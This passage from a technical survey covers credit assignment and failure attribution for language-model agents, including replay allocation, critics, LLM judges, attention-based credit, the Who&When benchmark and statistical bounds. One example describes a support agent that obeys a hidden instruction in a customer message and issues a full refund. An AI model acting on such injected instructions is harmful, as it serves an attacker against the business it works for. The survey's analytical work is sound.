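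Credit can also go out of date, because it depends on which version of the agent finishes the task. In an audit of 1,200 decisions, the true credit changed by 0.01 on average after one training update and by 0.04 after eight. It changed most for searches, which determine what evidence the agent can find later.

### Spending a limited replay budget

The simplest plan is to replay every step equally often. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this for mathematical reasoning, adapting the branching rollouts of Schulman and colleagues to text. It ran several extra continuations from every intermediate step and calculated each step's advantage from their average results.

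VinePPO uses continuations from saved steps in place of a critic, a neural network that learns to predict state values. The critic in the standard method barely beat random guessing at comparing alternative next steps. VinePPO reached the standard methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, although each round of training usually took longer. Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success, so many of the continuations measured values that had hardly changed.

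PCCC-RL concentrates its replays instead. Let w be the expected squared prediction error of a decision, multiplied by the squared strength of its influence on training, and let c be the cost of replaying it. Replaying the decision with probability p contributes w/p to the variance and pc to the expected cost. The lowest total variance for a given budget comes from

p = √(w / (ηc)),

where η is a constant that makes the total cost fit the budget. The result must also lie between the lowest allowed probability and 1.

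For example, suppose two decisions take the same resources to replay and have weights of 4 and 1. If both have a replay probability of 0.3, the variance is 4/0.3 + 1/0.3 = 16.7. Making the probabilities proportional to the weights, at 0.48 and 0.12, gives the same variance. The square-root rule gives 0.4 and 0.2, which lowers the variance to 15. An analyst who wants accurate credits but won't use them for training can leave the influence on training out of w.

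In practice the weights are predictions, and their advantage depends on the total budget. With the same number of generated tokens, PCCC-RL's allocation beat an even allocation by about one point on MuSiQue. At the highest amount of computation Meng and colleagues compared, the even allocation scored higher, 39.5% against 36.8%, although results varied by more than three points between training runs.

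### Branching where the context is shortened

When an agent's history becomes too long for the model to read, many systems replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. These steps give long tasks a natural set of places to branch. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) starts new continuations from the states just after compaction, restoring the task, the workspace and the execution counters along with the summary.

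FOCUS keeps a critic and uses replays to correct it where it seems to be most wrong. After each continuation, it chooses the next state to branch from by estimating how much one more result would reduce the error in each state's value:

g = [2κ²e² + (N − κ)σ²] / (κ + N)³.

N is the number of results so far, e² is the critic's estimated squared error, and σ² is the estimated variance of the results. κ is the number of results the critic's prediction counts as, which is 1 in the experiments. After one result, the formula reduces to e²/4.

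Suppose the critic estimates a 95% chance of success from a state. If the first run from that state fails, e² is about 0.31 and the priority is 0.077. If the run succeeds, e² is about 0.009 and the priority is 0.002, so the priority for checking the state is about 35 times as high after a failure.

Jiang and colleagues compared FOCUS with VinePPO and GRPO, a method that gives every step in a run the same credit. All three had the same generation budget per training step and used a model with 9 billion parameters. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step research, FOCUS scored 55.4%, GRPO 48.2% and VinePPO 46.6%. On DeonticBench, which requires applying legal rules to cases, FOCUS scored 56.5%, GRPO 52.4% and VinePPO 49.4%. With a 27-billion-parameter model, FOCUS's lead over GRPO on DeonticBench fell to 2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

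The comparison is hard on VinePPO, which received only one extra continuation at each compaction, too few to estimate a state's value well.

A better test of FOCUS's allocation rule changed only that rule. Choosing states at random scored 52.7% on DeonticBench, nearly four points below the full method. A rule called TRACE, which favors states likely to lead to both successes and failures, scored 55.9%, only 0.6 points below the full method. Avoiding uninformative states therefore seems to matter more than the exact formula.

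Branching only at compactions also gives every action between two compactions the same credit, so a decisive command looks as important as the routine file reads around it.

Compaction, which replaces the agent's history with a summary, can be an important step because the summary may leave out something the agent needs. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) restored the state at 197 compactions and, from each one, ran nine continuations with the full history and nine with the summary. The summary made the rest of the run longer in 151 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. It lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points in 11 cases. With nine runs on each side, the standard error of the difference can reach 24 points, so some of those 11 drops may be due to chance.

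To find harmful compactions with fewer replays, Min and colleagues use successive halving. They run one pair of continuations for every compaction, a second pair for the half with the worst results, and a third for the worst half of those. For 100 compactions, this takes 175 pairs instead of 300. But a harmful compaction may be dropped if its first pair happens to turn out well, and the compactions that remain will tend to look worse than they are. Min and colleagues use the remaining compactions only to suggest changes to the instructions for writing summaries, and choose among five revised versions by testing each on complete runs.

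## Cheap signals of importance in long tasks

Replaying every step of a long run wastes effort on the many steps that hardly affect the outcome. *CARL* measured how unevenly steps affect the outcome for agents that answer questions by searching for and reading documents. An agent resampled its action at 294 states from 70 questions. The choice had almost no effect on the final reward in more than half of the states, while the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4 in about 10% of them.

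If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and a value above 0.4 means that between 20% and 80% of the redrawn actions lead to a correct answer. Ten percent of 294 is about 29 states, so at least about 40 of the 70 questions had no state this critical.

After each redrawn action, the agent always continued with its most likely output. This "greedy" continuation removes the agent's later random choices, so each action needs fewer rollouts. It also means the result measures how much the decision matters when the agent acts greedily afterward. For the backup choice in the database task, the standard deviation of the expected reward falls from 0.09 to 0.05, because a greedy agent never runs script Y, where a backup helps most.

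Greedy continuation can also exaggerate importance. Suppose two search queries each lead to a correct answer half the time when the agent behaves normally. Greedy continuation gives each query one fixed ending. If one ending is right and the other wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5, even though the queries are equally good.

States before a search or a page visit tended to be more critical than states before reading or answering, and the first few states tended to be more critical than later ones. Neither the type of action nor its position was enough to identify the critical states, so researchers have looked for signals they can calculate at each step without replaying it.

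Researchers can test such a signal by comparing it with importance measured by replays, or by training an agent with it and checking whether the agent improves. Improvement in the agent is weaker evidence that the signal measures importance, because an agent can also improve when it sees more varied actions or gets rewards more often. The two tests gave conflicting results in the PCCC-RL experiments, where the variant with the smallest error in its training signal produced a worse agent.

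### Entropy of the next action

*CARL* uses the entropy of the agent's next action as a proxy for importance. It estimates this entropy by sampling several actions, computing each one's average negative log-probability per token, and averaging across the samples. Critical states had higher entropy than uncritical ones (p = 0.002, Cliff's delta = 0.42).

Cliff's delta is the probability that a random critical state has higher entropy than a random uncritical one, minus the probability that it has lower entropy. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.42 means the critical state has higher entropy in 71% of pairs and lower in 29%. The p-value shows only that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

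That is too much overlap to identify single steps reliably. Suppose 10% of states are critical and entropy is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. If an analyst flagged the 10% of states with the highest entropy, only about 27% of the flagged states would be critical. This is better than the 10% expected from random flagging, but the analyst would still miss almost three-quarters of the critical states.

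Some of the agreement between entropy and criticality also follows from their definitions. *CARL* measures criticality by redrawing actions from the agent's own policy, so if the agent always does the same thing, both its entropy and its criticality are zero. When the agent's actions do vary, more variation doesn't necessarily mean that more is at stake, as with the choice of text editor in the database task. Language models pose a further problem, because two differently worded searches count as different actions even if they return the same pages.

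Huang and colleagues' rule for classical agents has the opposite sign to *CARL*'s, but their idea of a critical state includes the harm from actions that the agent avoids, which *CARL*'s definition leaves out.

Entropy fails most seriously as a signal of importance when an agent is confidently wrong. In one example, agents had to name the spouse of the singer Rosanne Cash. An agent trained with GRPO read that she had married Rodney Crowell in 1979 and answered immediately. The agent trained with *CARL*'s method searched once more and found her second husband, John Leventhal. If an agent nearly always stops at the first marriage, its entropy is low at the step that causes the wrong answer. *CARL* acknowledges that its method will do worse than GRPO in such cases because it won't explore the alternatives, and recommends the method only for models that already have some competence at the task.

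In training, the method starts new rollouts from the states with the most entropy relative to the number of actions already tried there. It then updates the model only on actions from states where it has tried at least two actions. With a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 32 actions per question, the trained agent scored 59.2% on word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 57.4% for GRPO. The method updated the model on 72% fewer actions per question (32.0 instead of 115.2).

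This reduction is weak evidence about entropy because the method starts 16 branches per question, which limits it to 32 actions for updates however it chooses where to branch. It also generated more actions than GRPO during the rollouts, 141.3 per question against 115.2.

With up to 10 actions per question, a version that branched from random states scored 56.2%, compared with 58.4% for the version that used entropy to choose them and 57.0% for GRPO. Using entropy to choose where to branch therefore helped. It may have identified the important decisions, or it may have avoided states where the agent would have repeated the same action, which leaves nothing to compare.

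### Disagreement among candidate actions

*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to robot movements instead of text. It studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. Such a model can propose several sequences at each step, and a small second network, the verifier, picks one to carry out. Park and colleagues expected the verifier's choice to matter when the proposals differ, for example just before the robot grasps an object, and to matter little while the arm moves through empty space.

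One method samples 32 proposals in each state and records the model's internal representation of each, a list of numbers. Its signal of importance is the variance of each number across the proposals, averaged over the list.

They then compared this signal with replays from 500 saved states in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. They restored the simulator to each state, carried out each proposal, and let the original model finish the task. They measured a state's true importance as the success rate after the best proposal minus the average success rate over all proposals. The rank correlation between this measure and the signal was 0.49, so one ranking accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

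This is the most direct check of any of these signals, but noise can inflate the reference measure. Suppose all 32 proposals have a 50% chance of success and the analyst runs each one ten times. The best proposal will appear about 32 percentage points better than the average, even though the choice makes no difference. This false importance is largest where success is most uncertain. If the proposals also vary more in those states, it will raise the correlation. Otherwise, it will mostly make a true relationship look weaker.

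Like entropy, the signal is zero when the model keeps proposing the same wrong movement. The reference measure compares only the model's own proposals, so it is also zero in this case, and the test can't reveal the failure.

Park and colleagues used the signal to give some states more weight when training the verifier. Compared with weighting all states equally, this raised the success rate in RoboCasa from 34.9% to 38.1% with one robot model and from 50.6% to 54.7% with another. On a real robot arm, the rate rose from 65.6% (63 of 96 attempts) to 71.9% (69 of 96), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

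### Critics far from the end of a task

A critic can score a step with one extra calculation, but the critic in VinePPO's experiments was only slightly better than chance at comparing possible next steps. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, asked whether this poor accuracy depends on how much of the task remains.

They worked with ALFWorld's household tasks and with WebShop, a simulated online store. Their test had four parts:

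1. Take a point partway through a run and sample several possible next actions.
2. Run several continuations after each action and average the returns.
3. For each pair of actions, check whether the critic gives the higher score to the one with the higher average.
4. Sort the starting points into three equal groups by the number of steps left.

The critic came from PPO, a standard training method. Its accuracy at ordering pairs fell with distance from the end of the task and approached random guessing in the farthest group. Its accuracy also fluctuated during training instead of improving steadily.

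A critic can predict returns well and still be useless for comparing actions. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. A critic that predicts from task difficulty alone explains 64% of the variance in outcomes, but it gives every action in a state the same score, so it can't rank them.

Some of the apparent decline may come from the replays. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and each is replayed ten times, the better action has the higher average in only about 70% of the pairs that don't tie. Even a perfect critic would seem wrong in the other 30%. When two actions are closer in value, the replays identify the better one less reliably, so a critic's measured accuracy can fall even if the critic hasn't changed.

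Liu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic that predicts whether the task will succeed. The credit for a step comes from changes in this prediction. Like RUDDER's credits, each change reflects both the effect of the action and luck in the environment's response. A constant λ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight later changes in the run receive.

Their analysis gives one reason why distance matters. If every predicted probability is within ε of the true one, the average credits put two actions in the right order whenever their true success probabilities differ by more than

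2(1 − λ^(H−1))ε,

where H is the number of steps from the action to the end. With λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, this is half a percentage point when H is 2 and about nine points when H is 50. Near the end, the credit depends mostly on the actual outcome, while far from the end it depends mostly on predictions. Since most choices in *CARL*'s experiment hardly changed the reward, a nine-point limit would leave many early decisions unresolved.

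On BFCL-v4, which tests whether agents call software functions correctly, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.75% with SCALE and 36.25% with PPO. A version of SCALE without the success prediction still scored 43.25%, so better credit from that prediction can't explain the whole gain. The evidence about the new critic itself is that its loss was smoother and it explained more of the variance. As the example of easy and hard tasks shows, neither result establishes that a critic can order actions. Liu and colleagues did not report repeating the ordering test on SCALE.

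### Asking another model

Researchers can ask an existing model to judge each step instead of training a critic. Its judgments depend heavily on how much of the run it sees and which question it is asked. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*. They showed six models either the whole run or only the run up to an action, with explicit success labels hidden. They then asked either for the probability that the task would succeed after the action or whether the action made a useful contribution. Three of the six models were "decision models", which return a choice or a probability instead of text.

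They checked the judges on 462 ALFWorld runs. In each one they labeled "milestones", actions that achieve a subgoal such as heating a mug, and "no-ops", actions that change nothing and reveal nothing new. With the whole run visible, the average scores from JEV, a commercial decision model, were:

| Question | Milestones | Other actions | No-ops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
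| Did the action contribute? | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The success question works poorly here because a judge that has seen the ending can give the same answer for every action. Within a single run, milestones scored only 0.05 higher than no-ops on this question but 0.36 higher on the contribution question. All six models showed a larger gap when asked about contribution.

Seeing the whole run helps in scoring steps that prepare for something later. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it put the mug there cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. From the run so far, JEV gave opening the microwave a contribution score of 0.20 and putting the cold mug in the cabinet 0.79. With the whole run visible, opening the microwave rose to 0.76. The premature placement fell only to 0.60, still above the 0.50 for walking to the microwave. Yet the agent had to undo the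 placement, and it could not have heated the mug without the walk.

The labels are also a limited stand-in for importance. An agent at a sink with a dirty mug may clean it in almost every continuation, so cleaning is a milestone even though redrawing the action would change little. A no-op can be decisive if it uses up the last action the agent is allowed. Agreement with the labels shows that a judge can recognize progress, but not that it can predict what would have happened after another choice.

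Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding them to GRPO's usual credit. The success rates were:

| What JEV saw | What it was asked | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO alone) | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Run so far | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Run so far | Did the action contribute? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
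| Whole run | Did the action contribute? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The figures for GRPO alone come from an earlier paper, so comparisons among the four judging methods are more reliable than comparisons with GRPO alone. When the judge had access to the whole run, the question that better separated milestones from no-ops also produced the better agent, by 13.6 points on ALFWorld and 3.1 on WebShop. This connects training results to how well the scores agree with labels, but not to how well they agree with replays.

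JEV completed only 42.9% of the same ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself, about half the rate of the best agent it helped to train. When the task was to heat a mug and put it somewhere, JEV often favored putting the mug down before heating it. A judge that sees the whole run can take into account what the early steps led to, but a supervisor who wants to stop a dangerous action has only the run so far, as JEV did when it made the error with the mug. Scoring every action cost between $22 and $30 per training run.

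### Attention

Reading a language model's own attention requires no replays and no second model. *AttnSR* (2026) uses attention to spread a run's reward over its steps. It gives the final step a relevance of 1 and works backward:

relevance of step k = 0.85 × Σ (relevance of step j) × G(j, k),

where the sum covers all later steps j, and G(j, k) measures how much attention step j pays to step k. Suppose the final step has a G of 0.3 with step 2 and 0.1 with step 1, and step 2 has a G of 0.4 with step 1. Step 2 then has a relevance of 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255. Step 1 has 0.85 × (0.1 + 0.4 × 0.255) = 0.172, about half of which comes through step 2.

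After reducing the relevance of recent steps, which tend to attract more attention, the method converts the results into shares that add up to 1. It then divides a total reward of

0.25 × confidence × (outcome − recent average outcome)

among the steps before the last. Confidence lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the attention is concentrated and the model's layers agree. If the recent success rate is 60% and confidence is 1, the earlier steps of a successful run share +0.10, and those of a failed run share −0.15.

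Every step in a run therefore gets credit with the same sign. If an agent makes a mistake and later corrects it, the correction may place high attention on the mistake, and both will then be rewarded if the run succeeds. *AttnSR* describes attention as a heuristic, not as evidence of causal contribution. This caution is consistent with the weak correlations Bogdan and colleagues found between attention and the effects of resampling sentences.

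The evidence for the method comes from training. On 274 ALFWorld tasks, the method raised the success rate from 91.2% with PPO to 97.1%, cutting failures from 24 to 8. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%. On WebShop it rose from 40.2% to 41.0%, while the average score for partial success fell by a point. Only the ALFWorld gain remained statistically significant after a correction for testing three benchmarks. Each method had a single training run, so the significance test doesn't account for variation between training runs.

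*AttnSR* also tested rewards that grow with the step number and ignore attention. This version reached 92.3% on ALFWorld, so adding rewards to intermediate steps wasn't enough to produce most of the gain. But this version also left out the confidence factor, which changes how much reward each run receives, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that factor from the effect of the attention pattern. A cleaner control would keep each run's total reward and shuffle the shares among its steps.

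## Finding the step that made a run fail

Developers who read the log of a failed run usually want to know which step to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a problem with a measurable score. They call a step a decisive error if it is a mistake and correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The steps before it stay as they were, and the steps after it change to fit the correction. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause:

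t* = min {t : the run failed, but would have succeeded with step t corrected}.

In the failed database run, skipping the backup is a decisive error, and so is running script Y if script X would have worked. Either way, skipping the backup counts under the definition as the step that made the run fail, because it came first.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs in which teams of language-model agents tried to answer real-world questions. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled a new team for each question, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and have 5 to 130 steps.

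Three experts divided the logs among themselves and marked the responsible agent and step in each one. This took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which labeled a similar dataset in much the same way, measured agreement before the discussions with Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

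Annotators can agree on a single label through discussion even if their reasons for disagreeing remain. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several experts' labels for each run, because people with different ideas about how to solve a task can reasonably blame different steps.

### The first scores

Zhang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o look for the labeled step in three ways. In "all at once", the model read the whole log. In "step by step", it read one more step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake. In "binary search", it picked the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake, then repeated the process on that half.

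Step by step found the labeled step most often, in 14.2% of cases. This figure averages results over the two groups of logs, with and without access to the correct answer. Picking steps at random would average 11.6%. All at once was best at naming the responsible agent (53.5%) but found the step only 8.7% of the time, which is worse than random. In the Magentic-One logs, though, 43% of its guesses were within five steps of the label. All three methods' exact accuracy was close to zero for the longest of these logs, those with more than 90 steps.

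### Reading causes from the log

Most methods published in 2026 also use only the log, but they organize it before looking for the error. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which divides the log into subtasks and links each step to the steps whose results it used. A language model writes what each subtask should have achieved, then works backward from the end to find where the run went wrong. CHIEF then discards errors that a step merely passed on and errors that the agents later corrected.

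*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that builds similar links and also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful attempt. Without the search for loops, its accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs fell from 50% to 33%. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model simulate the run with its steps corrected one after another and estimate how much each correction improves the final answer.

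Links between steps don't show which step was wrong. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of US presidents that were farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore has the decision model JEV judge whether each step used its source faithfully.

Two other methods learn from examples. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like and passes the most unusual 20% of steps, along with their neighbors, to an existing method such as CORRECT. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) describes a small network trained on the internal activations of a language model that reads the log.

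The table gives the share of logs in which each method found the labeled step. It also includes FAMAS, which reruns the whole task many times and compares the runs statistically, much as Pouget and colleagues did for game-playing agents.

| Method | Correct answer available? | Hand-crafted (58 logs) | Algorithm-generated (126 logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o | No | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | Yes | 7.0% | 25.5% |
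| CHIEF | No | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| CHIEF | Yes | 29.3% | 52.0% |
| EMFA | No | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | No | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| DCFA, best of six models | Yes | 24.1% | 53.2% |
| ReCast | Unclear | 33.3% | 45.4% (124 logs) |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT | Unclear | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| FAMAS | Yes | 41.4% | 23.8% |

The methods use nearly the same logs, but they don't always have access to the correct answer. That access raised CHIEF's accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs by 6.4 points, which is more than the gap between many competing methods. Published comparisons sometimes mix scores obtained with and without the answer. The DuoTrace comparison, for example, includes FAMAS's score with the answer and another method's score without it.

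The hand-crafted group is also too small to rank the leading methods. CHIEF found the labeled step in 17 of the 58 logs, BLADE and DuoTrace in 18 each, and EMFA in 19.

Much of the progress since 2025 comes from better models. When Guo and colleagues gave JEV the whole log at once, without the correct answer, it found 24.1% of the labeled steps in the hand-crafted logs and 50.0% in the algorithm-generated ones. GPT-4o had found 3.5% and 13.5% in the same way. Adding BLADE's links and checks raised JEV's accuracy by 6.9 and 4.0 points. When Guo and colleagues shuffled this evidence so that it referred to the wrong steps, accuracy was still 25.9% and 52.4%. The correct evidence led to the labeled step in only three more hand-crafted logs and two more algorithm-generated ones than the shuffled evidence.

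Methods find errors much more often when researchers have inserted the errors themselves. To build the benchmark Who&When Pro, researchers replay a successful run up to some step and then introduce a mistake (*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, 2026). BLADE found 80.9% of the inserted errors in Magentic-One runs, compared with 31.0% of the labeled errors in natural failures of the same system. ReCast reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from that benchmark.

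An inserted error has a known location, but it may be easier to spot than a natural one. The log can also reveal which step was inserted. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, only the inserted step didn't match the system's own record of its instructions. Guo and colleagues removed that record before testing.

### What counts as a correction

A score on Who&When measures agreement with experts who judged what a correction would have done. EMFA has a language model make the same kind of judgment, which Liao and colleagues note is consistent with how the experts produced the labels. A method can therefore score well by reasoning as the experts did, even where rerunning the task with the correction would lead to a different outcome from the one both predicted.

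Testing a correction with a rerun requires someone to supply a better action. A person who knows the answer could make almost any failed run succeed by writing it into a mistaken message. That success would show that the answer was useful but would reveal little about the mistake.

The later steps cause a similar problem. In the original definition, the later steps also change "to ensure correctness" after a mistake is corrected. If this is taken literally, correcting any mistake leads to success, so the first mistake is always the cause. If an agent misspells a heading and later gets a total wrong, the misspelling counts as the cause of the failure. In Jin and colleagues' version, the system continues on its own after the correction. This avoids the absurd result, but whether a step is decisive then depends on how well the agents perform afterward.

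It also depends on luck. If someone considers the choice of editor in the failed database run a mistake and changes it, a single rerun will usually succeed, and the choice of editor will count as the cause because it came first.

Picking the earliest decisive error is a convention. If script X would have worked, correcting either the backup or the script would have saved the run. A developer responsible for choosing scripts has good reason to look at the later mistake.

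Some runs have no decisive error. If a report contains two wrong figures, correcting one still leaves the report wrong. DCFA's definition covers such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one log, the agents had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure language. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. DCFA chose step 12, although the problem began at step 8.

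### Redrawing one step at a time

Causal Agent Replay, the method whose Shapley values divided the blame for the failed database run, can also test steps individually. Nobody has to supply a better action, because the agent chooses again. For each step, Shah's procedure is:

1. Restore the state before the step, keeping all earlier actions as they were.
2. Have the same agent choose its action again and continue to the end.
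3. Repeat this many times and calculate the failure rate.
4. Subtract that rate from the result of the original run, which is 1 for a failure, and calculate confidence intervals for the rate and the difference.

The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model from that step on.

For the failed database run, the expected results are:

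| Step redrawn | Failure rate | Drop from the original run | 95% interval for the rate with 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Backup | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Script | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.12 to 0.27 |

(The intervals assume that the 100 reruns match the expected rates exactly.)

The size of the drop makes the harmless choice of editor look as important as the backup and more important than the script, because an agent that redoes this choice also redoes all its later ones. More reruns would narrow the intervals but wouldn't correct this error.

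Shah therefore ignores the size of the drop and picks the latest step at which its confidence interval lies entirely above zero. This is the last point at which choosing again could have prevented the failure. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The rule selects the step where the agent decides to give the refund, because the decision has already been made by the time the agent issues it.

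In the database run, the rule selects the choice of script, because redrawing that choice still cuts the failure rate from 1 to 0.18. Who&When's definition would instead select the missing backup. If a developer followed the rule and made the agent always run script X, 5% of all runs would still fail, whereas none would fail if the agent always made a backup.

The step the rule selects can also depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the support agent reconsiders 2% of the time when it is about to issue the refund. With 20 reruns of that step, there is a 67% chance that every one ends in a refund, in which case the rule selects the earlier decision. With 1,000 reruns, about 20 would avoid the refund, so the effect is clearly above zero and the rule selects the refund step, even though choosing again there hardly ever helps.

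### Rerunning the original action

The rule can also misidentify the cause of a failure when luck affects the outcome after the last choice. Suppose an agent without a backup always runs script X, which fails this time but works in 90% of reruns. The rule identifies the choice of script as the cause of the failure, even though the agent made the same choice every time and only the luck changed. Shah's demonstrations avoid this problem by using simulated tools with reproducible results.

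A fairer comparison also reruns the original action, like the placebo group in a medical trial. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares changed actions with reruns of the original action from the same restored state, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. We can apply the same idea to redrawn actions in the failed database run:

| Step | Failure rate with the original action | Failure rate after redrawing it | Difference |
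|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Backup | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Script | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The editor no longer appears to matter. The differences are the negated advantages of the three original actions, so this comparison measures how much each choice raised the risk of failure. It does not establish whether a different choice would have saved this particular run.

### Tests with known answers

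Shah checked the software on artificial tasks with known causes. In a three-step task where only the middle choice mattered, the latest-step rule identified that choice. In another task, the third step had no effect, and the run failed only if the first two steps both went wrong. Each of those two steps went wrong with probability 0.3. The exact Shapley values for the three steps are 0.455, 0.455 and 0, and the software's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

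The second task also shows how single-step results count the same effect twice. Redrawing the first step lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, because the run then fails only if both steps go wrong again. Redrawing the second lowers it to 0.3. The drops of 0.91 and 0.7 add up to 1.61, but the original choices together raised the risk by only 0.91.

These tests show that the calculations work on tasks built to fit the method's assumptions. Shah did not report a score on Who&When, so it is unclear how often the latest-step rule would agree with the experts. The two are likely to disagree on runs with several decisive errors, because the experts looked for the earliest one.

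### Replacing an action with a better one

AgenTracer, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained to find errors partly on reruns in which a corrected action replaced the agent's action. According to Jin and colleagues, its training data also included failures that researchers created by inserting faults. Once trained, it analyzes a log without rerunning anything. Wang and colleagues list its accuracy when it isn't given the correct answer as 20.7% on the hand-crafted logs and 37.3% on the others, below CHIEF on both.

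Replacing an action can reveal a bad habit that redrawing it would miss. If an agent never makes backups, redrawing the decision changes nothing, but replacing it with "make a backup" prevents every failure.

The replacement has to be something the agent could reasonably have done, or the comparison is unfair. An analyst who knows why script Y failed could write one that avoids the fault, but the agent had no way to foresee the problem. *CoLFA* (2026), another log-based method, addresses this by instructing its model to judge each action by the information available at that step.

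### Combining logs and reruns

Reading logs is much cheaper than rerunning tasks. FAMAS used about 432,000 tokens for each hand-crafted log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF, and its accuracy advantage on those logs disappeared on the shorter ones. BLADE processed 1,228 logs for an estimated total of $1.90. A developer could therefore use a log-based method on every failure and save reruns for the steps it flags.

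DuoTrace's detector could reduce the number of reruns needed. In 91% of the hand-crafted logs, the 20% of steps it selected included the one that experts had labeled. These logs average about 52 steps, so an analyst would test 11 steps instead of 52. At 100 reruns per step, that is 1,100 reruns instead of 5,200, though the analyst would still need to rerun the original actions for comparison. The 91% applies to steps that experts chose, so the detector may catch a smaller share of the steps with a large measured effect.

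## What can be guaranteed statistically

Reading a log can flag a suspicious step, and rerunning the task can put a number on it. How far anyone can rely on that number depends on which of three claims it supports:

- **The estimate is unbiased.** Its average over many repetitions would equal the step's true importance. A single estimate can still be far off, like the corrected credit of 18.1 for a decision whose true credit was 0.2.
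- **The interval covers the true importance of one step.** The procedure produces intervals that contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. Shah calculates intervals of this kind for redrawn steps.
- **The list contains all the critical steps of a run.** This claim is much stronger, because the intervals for every step have to be right at the same time. With 100 independent 95% intervals, about five will miss on average, and the chance that none does is only 0.6%.

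A certificate makes the second or third claim and states the assumptions behind it.

### The cost of an interval

Suppose each rollout gives a result between 0 and 1, and the rollouts are independent. If p is the true average and p̂ is the average of N rollouts, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted probability of error, δ, and solving for N gives

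N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

To compare two actions with 95% confidence in both success rates, we can allow each interval an error probability of 0.025. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is then at most 0.05. For a margin of ±0.05, each action needs ln(80)/0.005 rollouts, which rounds up to 877.

Covering two actions at each of 100 steps takes 200 intervals, which must share the same 0.05 chance of error. Each action then needs 1,798 rollouts, or about 360,000 in all. That is 25 times as many as Bogdan and colleagues needed for an average reasoning trace. The estimated difference between two actions could still be off by up to 0.10, because one rate could be 0.05 too high and the other 0.05 too low.

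| What the intervals cover, with 95% confidence | Rollouts per action | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two success rates at one step, ±0.05 | 877 | 1,754 |
| Two success rates at each of 100 steps, ±0.05 | 1,798 | 359,600 |
| The difference at each of 100 steps, ±0.10 | 830 | 166,000 |
| Two success rates at each of 100 steps, ±0.025 | 7,190 | 1,438,000 |

The third row needs fewer samples than the second because it applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference. Two independent averages are unlikely to be off by the maximum in opposite directions, so the bound for a difference d becomes 2e^(−Nd²). If the branches share random numbers, they are no longer independent, so the same guarantee takes 1,659 pairs per step. Sharing usually makes the estimate more accurate, but the bound doesn't reflect this because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the results, not their variance.

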